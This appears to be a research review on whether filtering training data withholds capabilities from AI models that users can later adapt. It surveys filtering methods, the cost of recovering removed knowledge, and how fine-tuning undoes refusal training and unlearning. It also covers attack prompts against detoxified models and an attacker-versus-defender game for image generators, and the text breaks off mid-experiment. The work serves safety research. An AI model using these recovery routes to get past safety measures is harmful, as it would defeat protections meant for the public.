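# Which capabilities can be withheld by curating training data when models are cheap to adapt

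## How training data shapes a model, and how a finished model can be changed

Data curation means choosing the data an AI model learns from. Developers do it for many reasons, such as removing duplicates or keeping out private and copyrighted material. Some also do it for safety, removing a whole category of material before training, such as sexual images or text on dangerous viruses, so that the model never gains the ability that material would have taught it. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and the developers of several biological models have left viral sequences out of their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the practice is now one of the most common safeguards for language models that anyone can download.

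### Learning from examples

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and whatever the model keeps from its training, it keeps there. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model estimates how probable every possible next token is, given the ones before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates:

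p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When the model gives a low probability to the actual next token, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many such adjustments, the model has learned much more than spelling and grammar, because some knowledge of chemistry helps it predict the next word of a chemistry textbook.

This first and largest stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Developers then train this model further on much smaller datasets so that it follows instructions or does well at a particular kind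 of task.

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn a different task. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to remove it, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

In both cases the model imitates its data, which is the reason for leaving some things out. An image generator trained without pictures of tapirs has no direct way to learn what a tapir looks like. OpenAI's post on preparing its training images, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, says more generally that generative models are trained to match the distribution of their training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hold that a language model's capabilities are a distillation of the text it was trained on. If so,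 omitting a subject from the data should leave a gap in what the model can do. How complete the gap is depends on the rest of the data. A generator trained on pictures of pigs and short trunks may still produce a rough likeness of a tapir.

### How a filter works

Removing a category of training data means sorting documents, which is difficult mainly because there are so many. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure in unusual detail. The researchers had to sort hundreds of millions of documents to train a language model that lacked a certain body of biology, which serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

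The first filtering step was a keyword search, because it takes very little compute. A language model compiled a list of characteristic terms from 24,453 documents that belonged to the unwanted category. The list ran to about 6,000 terms, according to the accompanying blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. A program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to be flagged and passed without further checks.

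Keyword searches also flag harmless documents, because a word like "pathogen" appears in advice on washing hands as well as in virology papers. So the second step is a classifier, here a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. They ran it only on the flagged documents, and it gave each one a probability of belonging to the category. The third step is to leave out documents that score above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

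A developer can also skip the classifier and discard every document the keyword filter flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this in their stricter version, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main dataset.

Choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement. A low threshold catches nearly all of the unwanted material (high recall) but also removes plenty of harmless material (low precision). For DALL·E 2, OpenAI specified the kinds of violent and sexual images it wanted to remove, gathered a few hundred examples each of images that did and didn't fit the description, improved the classifier by having people label the difficult cases, and then set a low threshold to favour recall. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. It also reduced the frequency of captions containing the word "woman" by 14%, compared with only 6% for "man", and OpenAI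 had to reweight the remaining images in training to compensate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next model, the company changed the thresholds on its broad filters and added narrower filters for particular kinds of explicit image.

Cost limits the choice of classifier too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that did best on their test documents used a large model that was too expensive to run over the whole dataset, so they sorted the data with a much smaller model.

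These filters keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens. In one version, the model still reads a flagged token as context but is not trained to predict it. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces the token. Both versions keep the rest of the document in training, which is useful when only a sentence or two of a good article is unwanted.

Developers have to filter data before pretraining and before any later stage that adds new material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the 500 billion tokens of their main training stage and the 50 billion tokens of a final stage, which was weighted towards instructive and specialist texts. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something cannot run it on the finished model, and has to train a new model or patch the old one.

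### Adding what is missing through the input

A finished model is easier to change than its cost suggests. Two families of methods can change what it does. The cheaper one changes only the model's input and leaves its weights alone.

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples into the prompt. A user who wants translations from English into Chinese can include a few sentences with their translations, then add another English sentence for the model to translate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the method well known. In the paper's tests, prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 examples. GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. None of this involves training, so the model is unchanged when the conversation ends.

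Retrieval gives the model documents to read while it answers. If a city changed its parking rules last week, a model trained before then can't have learned the new rules, but if it is connected to a search engine, it can fetch the city's notice and answer from it. Developers rely on retrieval to keep their products up to date without repeating pretraining. EleutherAI compares it to an open-book exam. The comparison fits because a student who has never studied a subject can still copy an answer off the page if the student reads well enough to find it.

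An image model can similarly start from a picture instead of from noise alone. In inpainting, the user marks part of a picture and the model redraws only that part, for example to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph. Other forms of image editing rework the whole picture, such as turning a rough pencil sketch into a finished painting. The user's picture already determines much of the result, such as the pose, lighting and proportions, so the model only has to fill in details that fit.

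### Adding what is missing by further training

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, which changes the model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. The dataset can be tiny. Some methods teach an image generator a particular subject, such as the user's dog, from three to five photographs.

Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them, and it produces a new file as large as the original model. Adapters avoid this. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying its input by large tables of weights. Call one such table W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W untouched and adds a correction to it:

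W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin table with d rows and r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns. Their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. Training adjusts only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

LoRA needs far fewer numbers than a full update because the user can set the rank, r, very low. W holds d × k numbers, while B and A together hold r × (d + k). In the largest GPT-3 model, d is 12,288. A square table of that size has about 151 million entries, and a correction of rank 2 needs about 49,000. However, such a correction can push the model's output along only two directions, while a full update could push it along thousands. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that so little is enough because adapting a model to a new task mostly means redirecting what it has already learned, which is a simple change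 even in a huge network. In their tests, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most tasks. Applying it at rank 4 to a selection of the tables shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A 35-megabyte file is easy to share. Engineers use LoRA to adapt general language models to specialist fields, such as industrial 3D printing (*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, 2026). Many users never train anything because public websites offer a growing number of finished adapters, as *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes. Anyone with the same base model can therefore use an adapter that someone else trained.

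### Who can use which route

How a finished model can be changed depends largely on access to its weights. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface.

Prompting, retrieval and image editing all work through such a service, if it accepts documents or pictures. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, and can close an account. Fine-tuning and adapters need the weights, so a customer can use them with a closed model only if the developer agrees to run the training. With an open model, users can do all of this on their own hardware, unobserved. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never recall an open one. They add that the largest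 models still take substantial computing power and skill to fine-tune, which prevents some people from doing it.

### Why attention moved to the data

Filtering is an expensive way to make a model safer. Developers can apply two cheaper methods after pretraining. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, usually by rewarding it for answers that human raters approve of. Unlearning tries to erase the knowledge itself, for example by training the model until its internal processing of the unwanted subject becomes random.

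Neither refusal training nor unlearning has held up well against people who can change the model. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens it by accident. Researchers have also broken leading unlearning methods, which look more thorough, by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject. Those examples cannot have retaught the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Rathi and Radford conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it, because later training mostly steers how the model uses knowledge it already contains. Separate programs that screen prompts and answers do not help either, since anyone running an open model can leave them out.

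This is why researchers turned to filtering the training data. If a model never learned something, there is nothing hidden for an attacker to uncover, so Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences now available for open models. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2022 when it set its image filter to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching the model new things later by fine-tuning would be much easier than making it forget.

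But everyone who holds a model's weights, not just OpenAI, can easily teach it new things. Anyone who can attach a document or picture to a request can also do this to a lesser extent. What does leaving something out of the training data guarantee if someone else can supply it afterwards?

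## What it means to withhold a capability

A developer who filters training data can promise that certain documents or pictures were not in it. Most people who want that promise also care whether anyone can get the finished model to do the unwanted thing. A model can still do it after its developer has removed every targeted file. If a model was trained on all of those files, its developer can still prevent most users from getting it to do the unwanted thing by screening requests and outputs. So a definition of withholding has to cover more than the data.

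### Removal, suppression and refusal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims that people often treat as one. Removal means training a model without certain examples, so those examples cannot have shaped its weights. Suppression means making unwanted output less likely, whatever the weights contain. A developer can suppress output by training the finished model further or placing a filter between the model and the user.

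Removing material from the training data does not guarantee that a model can no longer produce something like it. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data held no unlicensed Disney artwork. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs of the character. Preventing this would mean removing more data, and Bogen and colleagues argue that there is no obvious place to stop. Removing every official picture of Spiderman would still leave pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human body would probably stop the model from drawing him, but would also leave it of little use.

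Suppression leaves the capability in place. It often requires the knowledge to be kept somewhere, since a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. Refusal training is also suppression, because a model that declines to answer may still have the answer in its weights.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of removal. "Untraining" a set of examples means producing the model that would have resulted from training on the rest of the dataset. "Unlearning" is more ambitious, because it means producing the model that would have resulted from training without any example of the concept that the set illustrates, including examples that nobody listed.

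They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that has many circles and few stars. If a developer removes two circles and a star and trains again, the new model still recognises circles, because it learned about them from the ones that remain. It may no longer recognise the star. A standard score expresses how much a model's success on one example x depends on having trained on it:

P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x)

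The score is close to zero for a typical photograph of a cat, since a model can learn the same thing from thousands of other photographs. It is high for a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair", because nothing else in the data would lead a model to that answer. Filtering therefore has the most effect on material unlike everything else in the dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that in practice a developer may be unable to list every example of a concept.

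Even perfect unlearning in this sense describes only the model as released, and it does little good if a user can reverse it in an afternoon. A usable definition therefore has to account for what users can do to the model. A developer withholds a capability from a group of people when none of them can make the model do the task to a given standard, either as released or after any adaptation they have the resources to make.

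On this definition, whether a capability is withheld depends on the user's access to the model and resources for adapting it. Suppose an image generator cannot draw a tapir from a written prompt but can after an hour of fine-tuning. Its developer has withheld this capability from customers who can only type prompts, but not from anyone who has the weights and an hour to fine-tune them.

### A game with a time limit

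Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, turn this dependence on the user into something measurable. They studied whether removing pictures of children from training data stops image generators from producing abuse imagery, and found that it gives limited protection in closed models and none in open ones. To test this they borrowed a device from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game between an attacker and a defender. A round runs as follows:

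1. The attacker adapts the developer's model by some chosen method.
2. The attacker picks a prompt and a pattern of starting noise.
3. The adapted model produces a picture.
4. The attacker wins if the picture has the properties the attacker wanted.

This description also covers someone who only types prompts, because step 1 can involve no adaptation. The properties an attacker wants can be loose or strict. The same model may be secure against an attacker who wants a realistic photograph in a particular style but not against one who accepts any crude likeness.

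Ideally no attacker could ever win. Creţu and colleagues explain why nobody can show this. The theory of image generators is not advanced enough for a proof, and an exhaustive test would have to try every possible prompt with every possible noise pattern. But attackers cannot try everything either. So the researchers ask whether a particular attacker needs an unreasonable amount of time, and count the model as secure against that attacker if

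t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model, t₂ is the time it takes to produce and check one picture, and t_max is whatever period the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years. Q is the number of tries the attacker needs for a good chance of success. If each try succeeds with probability r, then all of n independent tries fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is the smallest n for which

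1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the chance of success that the attacker wants.

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from producing pictures of tapirs. Without filtering, one prompt in five produces an acceptable picture, so r is 0.2, and an attacker who wants a 95% chance of getting one needs 14 tries. Filtering the training data lowers r to 0.02, and the attacker then needs 149 tries. At five seconds per try, the filter adds about eleven minutes to the attack, even though a tenfold reduction in r would look impressive in a report on the model.

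When r is small and α is 0.95, Q is close to 3 divided by r, so halving the success rate only doubles the work. To hold off the same attacker for 20 years by lowering r alone, the developer would have to reduce it to about one in 42 million. A test of a few thousand prompts could not confirm a rate that low.

Creţu and colleagues say that existing adaptation methods take under an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply. Suppose an hour of fine-tuning brings r back from 0.02 to 0.2. Fine-tuning would waste time if the attacker wanted only one tapir, since 149 tries with the filtered model take only twelve minutes. But each further tapir takes about 250 seconds on average with the filtered model and 25 seconds with the adapted one, so the time saved makes up for the hour after 16 pictures. If the attacker publishes the adapter, everyone else's t₁ falls to the time it takes to download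 a file.

Under this formula, developers of open and closed models also have different targets. The developer of a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune can ignore t₁ but needs Q to be enormous. The developer of an open model needs t₁ itself to approach t_max, so in practice adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

The result holds only for the attackers tested. A more inventive attacker may find a prompt with a higher r, so a measured Q is only an upper bound on the number of tries needed. The game also suits pictures better than knowledge, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a tapir, but a person who asks a technical question usually can't tell which of the model's answers is correct. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options has an r of 0.25, so it gives the correct answer at least once in 11 tries with 95%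 probability, but a user who can't recognise that answer gains nothing. For knowledge, researchers therefore measure how much the model has learned, in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### The gap, the slowdown and the recovery cost

The simplest measure of how well a capability has been withheld is the gap in performance between a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, before anyone adapts either. Researchers may measure performance by the number of correct answers on an exam or by the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse on unrelated subjects.

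A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford also estimate how much pretraining compute an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at medical text as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one thirtieth of the original compute after filtering whole documents and less than one seven-thousandth after removing single tokens. They call these compute slowdowns of 30 times and 7,000 times.

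Such large ratios arise because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by only 11%. Conversely, a filtered model whose loss is 10% higher has a slowdown of 1.1²⁰, or almost 7 times, and one whose loss is 56% higher has a slowdown of about 7,000 times.

The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much computing an attacker needs to get the knowledge back. An attacker starts from a finished model that already reads and writes well and lacks one subject. The attacker's recovery effort is the data, computing, money and skill needed to bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered one. In the same experiments, the largest model took roughly nine times as much fine-tuning to recover from token removal as from document filtering,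 while the slowdowns from the two methods differ by a factor of more than 200.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with several methods side by side. Besides the two kinds of filtering, they tested unlearning applied to a filtered model, and a method of their own that adds suppression to pretraining. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step on the removed medical text that pushes the model to predict that text worse. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters, were:

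| Training method | Extra loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning produced the model with the least knowledge, but that knowledge was among the easiest to restore. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would have ranked unlearning first. Restoring the knowledge also took little data. The models were pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, while 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel. Even the two million tokens in the last row are only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

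Whether filtering becomes more effective as models grow also depends on the measure. Rathi and Radford report that it does, and their slowdown measure supports this. But in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, undoing document filtering took 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning for the smallest model and 100,000 for one nine times its size. The larger model needs more compute per token, so the attacker's total compute still rises, but much less steeply than the slowdown.

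The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a capability depends heavily on how recovery is measured. Maiwald and colleagues call a model recovered when it equals the unfiltered model "on the metric in question". Fine-tuning on medical papers may improve a model's predictions of medical papers partly by teaching it their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer a question about medicine. This may be one reason why 100,000 tokens were enough in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, which they tested with questions about biology, resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. The two experiments also differed in model size and data.

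The unfiltered model is also a somewhat arbitrary standard for recovery. Matching it is harmless if it was never good enough to help anyone do harm. If it was far better than an attacker requires, the attacker can stop before matching it and so needs less training than full recovery would take.

Restoring a withheld capability costs far more if the attacker has to create the missing data than if they can download it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for a fine-tuning run as long as those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100, provided that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more, and they expect the data to be the obstacle. The public collection of biology papers they used is fairly harmless,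 and it belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble, although they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect.

### Capabilities and dispositions

All of these measures concern what a model can do. Developers also filter data to change a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do, for instance to make it less abusive. The evidence that filtering achieves this is much weaker.

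In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content. The forum's share ranged from 0 to 25%. They then had the models continue passages about demographic groups and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. The model trained only on clean text scored 41, and the one with 10% forum text scored almost 50. Filtering out the forum text therefore made the model less toxic before any detoxification, but left it far from incapable of producing toxic text.

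The order reversed once the researchers tried to make the models politer, with the model trained on forum text now scoring lower than the clean one. Steering finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushes the model away from it during writing. Gentle steering brought the clean model down to 36 and the forum-text model down to 16. Training on another AI model's preferences between answers gave 39 for the clean model and 27 for the other. Asking for respectful language in the prompt gave 32 and 29, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave 39 and 38. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so a developer can adjust that representation without changing much else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with forum text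 than from that of the clean model.

The evidence about deliberate attacks is thinner. Without steering, automatically generated attack prompts succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. That difference of 15 prompts out of 200 could be chance, and strong steering also did more damage to the other model's ordinary writing.

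In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on only the safest part. They then taught it to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, since harmless fine-tuning like this is known to weaken refusals. The model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the text. When they added rewritten versions of the harmful text that explained the dangers, the rate fell to 33.6%. Examples of polite refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and texts with moral lessons to 20.0%.

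Maini and colleagues conclude that "safety is not about censorship", and that a model never trained on harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. But they measure how often a model complies with requests, and a model can comply without having the knowledge to give a useful answer. A filter could raise the compliance rate and still remove the knowledge that would make compliance dangerous.

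To reconcile these findings with their own success in biology, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. They speculate that it does not work for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. This fits the observation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some types of data are disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities, because a filter can work well only where the responsible data form a recognisable part of the training set.

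An experiment by Rathi and Radford gives the hypothesis some support. They trained their models with little medical knowledge to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models trained without medical tokens refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The researchers suggest that such a model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. Toxic language provides no such signal, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. Models trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

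Toxicity is a hard case because only part of it depends on knowledge that a filter could remove. A thorough filter might withhold the knowledge needed to use an obscure slur correctly, but a model can also be cruel in everyday vocabulary, which any model that writes fluent English has. A rough test of whether filtering can withhold an unwanted behaviour is how much a user would have to tell the model to get it. A user can ask for rudeness in one sentence, but may have to find and supply pages of correct detail to get a laboratory technique that the model has never encountered.

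### The argument for curation

The case for leaving data out, where the aim is to withhold a capability and not merely to keep certain files out of a dataset, rests on four premises:

1. The developer can find the unwanted category in the training data and remove it.
2. The kept data do not let the model rebuild what the filter took out.
3. No cheap route, such as a prompt, a document, a picture or some further training, supplies the capability afterwards.
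4. People who want the capability have no unfiltered substitute at hand.

If all four premises are true, these people cannot cheaply get the capability from this model or from another source. Premises 1 and 2 concern the model at release, and a large gap in performance is evidence for both. Which of the two is at risk depends on how the developer defines the category. If the category is unlicensed Disney artwork, CommonCanvas satisfies premise 1 but fails premise 2, because the model learned from holiday photographs how to generate Mickey Mouse. If the category is any picture of Mickey Mouse, premise 1 fails because the developers never removed those photographs. A broader category protects premise 2, but it makes the search harder and removes more harmless material.

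Premise 3 concerns what it takes to recover the capability, which cannot be established by testing the released model alone. The premise may also hold for some groups but not others. Premise 4 is the only one the developer cannot make true by working on the model, because it depends on what other developers have released and what people can already find in a library or through a search engine.

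## What filters miss and what a model can work out from the rest

Suppose a developer has a billion training documents, and 1% of them belong to a category that the developer wants to remove. The filter catches 95% of that category (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of everything else (its false-positive rate). Both rates sound good, but over a billion documents they produce this:

| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
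|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9.5 million | 49.5 million | 59 million |
| Kept | 0.5 million | 940.5 million | 941 million |

The filter misses half a million unwanted documents. It also throws away 49.5 million harmless ones, so only about 16% of what it removes belonged to the category. This last figure is the filter's precision, and it depends heavily on how rare the category is:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

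A filter's precision is pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where p is the category's share of the data, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. A filter with 95% precision on a test set in which half of the documents belong to the category has a precision of less than 2% when the category makes up 0.1% of the data. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will perform on web data.

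Using a second filter to check what the first one flags reduces wrongful removals but misses more unwanted documents. Suppose a keyword search flags 95% of the category and 8% of everything else, and a classifier with the rates above then checks only the flagged documents. If the two make their mistakes independently, precision rises to about 70%. But an unwanted document now stays in the data if either filter misses it, so the number missed nearly doubles, to 975,000.

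Real filters involve the same trade-off between precision and recall. Glarou and Jaggi built a classifier that scores a random medical document above a random non-medical one 98% of the time. They needed high precision because their method trains the model against every document the classifier selects. At the threshold they chose, 94% of the selected documents were medical, but the classifier found only 51% of the medical documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their biology classifier had 98% recall but only 44% precision, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

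### How much the missed documents matter

In the example, half a million documents make up only 0.05% of the data that the filter keeps. The evidence is mixed on whether a model learns anything from so small a share.

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of filtering mistakes using simple short stories in English and Spanish. They tried to produce a model that knew no Spanish while deliberately leaving some of the Spanish stories in the training data. Even a few quickly improved the model's Spanish. They also cite work on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, which found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of documents that filters miss, larger models need more accurate filters.

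Their own method tolerates more labelling mistakes than filtering does. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets documents labelled as unwanted change only that part, and sets it to zero after training. In experiments where the unwanted subject was Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories also changed mostly the reserved part. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, went unlabelled, the final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. But the largest model in these experiments had only 64 million parameters.

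Other experiments suggest that a model can learn almost nothing from rare material. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its data, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Below such a threshold, longer training barely helped. A smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Gu and colleagues argue that training uses a model's limited capacity for whatever reduces the loss most, and that rare facts reduce it too little to be learned.

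This does little to reassure the developer of a large model, because the threshold falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues also got models to learn more by training them on fewer biographies, each repeated more often. By the same logic, half a million missed documents may teach a model very little if each covers a different subject, but may teach it a few facts well if they keep repeating them, even though the filter's recall is the same in both cases.

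### Where the category ends

The discussion so far has treated every document as either in the category or outside it. Dual-use material, which has both harmful and beneficial applications, is harder to classify, and it makes up much of what worries developers. A paper explaining why a virus spreads easily between mammals is useful to people who design vaccines and to people who want the virus to spread. Two experts might label the paper differently, and improving the classifier would not settle their disagreement.

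This problem arises even with harmless stand-ins. Rathi and Radford wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, so they had to decide which subjects belonged to each. Their medical test includes questions on anatomy, virology and genetics. Individual documents also mix subjects. In a sample resembling the medical documents that Glarou and Jaggi selected, the labels marked only 71% of the tokens as medical, and a filter that removes whole documents would discard the other 29% too. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that removing single tokens damaged biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

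Shilov and colleagues compared two filters by training models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The model trained with the strict filter knew less biology, so models must learn some biology from articles on those neighbouring subjects. It was also worse at the neighbouring subjects, and restoring its biology took only slightly more fine-tuning, 92 million tokens instead of 85 million. The weak filter also reduced knowledge of the neighbouring subjects somewhat, since biology articles help a model learn medicine.

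### What over-removal costs

Filtering usually does little damage to a model's abilities in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their main dataset, trained on some of the remaining data twice to make up the difference, and saw no decline in unrelated abilities. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, both filters slightly improved the model's general knowledge because more of the training went to other subjects.

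Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a reason to expect the performance lost to filtering to grow. They studied quality filters, which remove repetitive, badly written or non-English pages, rather than filters for dangerous subjects. They trained models on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. The researchers project that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token archive would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain useful when computing power is scarce.

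Their finding suggests that a large model loses something useful when documents are removed by mistake, even documents that look worthless. It doesn't show that a developer should stop removing dangerous material, because it is about how well models predict ordinary text. The filter in the opening example removes 5% of all harmless documents. Few users would notice if these came evenly from every subject, but classifiers make most of their mistakes on documents that resemble the target. A biology filter therefore removes far more than 5% of the harmless immunology and far less than 5% of the cookery.

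Mohri and colleagues also added pages with the words in random order, and even these improved sufficiently large models. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". If models can learn from such text, a developer cannot assume that fragments of an unwanted subject are harmless just because a person couldn't understand them.

### Skills learned from traces

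GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned basic French from fragments and could use it when suitably prompted. Rathi and Radford recall that its training documents were in English but occasionally contained a French phrase, such as a quoted saying. To prevent this learning, a document filter would have had to discard whole English pages because of a few French words.

Researchers have since measured how much such traces contribute to translation. In a test on a smaller version of Google's PaLM model, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) found that passages paired with their translations made up 0.5% of the training data but had an outsized effect on translation quality. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained without any documents containing more than one language, which made up about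 2% of the data. Their scores on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by 56%. Restoring only the documents that paired passages with their translations, about 0.3% of the data, brought the score back to 91% of its original level.

However, the same models answered questions across languages about as well as before. Translation relies on knowing which word in one language corresponds to which in another, and parallel text supplies that directly. The models could apparently learn the more general ability to answer questions across languages from text in each language separately. Because the filter affected the two abilities so differently, a developer who tested only one of them would have misjudged how well it worked.

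*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model given all its parallel text at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out. Traces may therefore need to recur throughout training to have a lasting effect. Documents that a filter misses are likely to be spread throughout training, because developers usually shuffle the data.

### Combining scattered hints

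A model may also be able to work out a fact that no document contains. The question behind the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from indirect evidence spread over many other documents if a developer filtered out every statement of it.

The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples that gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not copy the answer from a nearby city. The distances also contained some random error.

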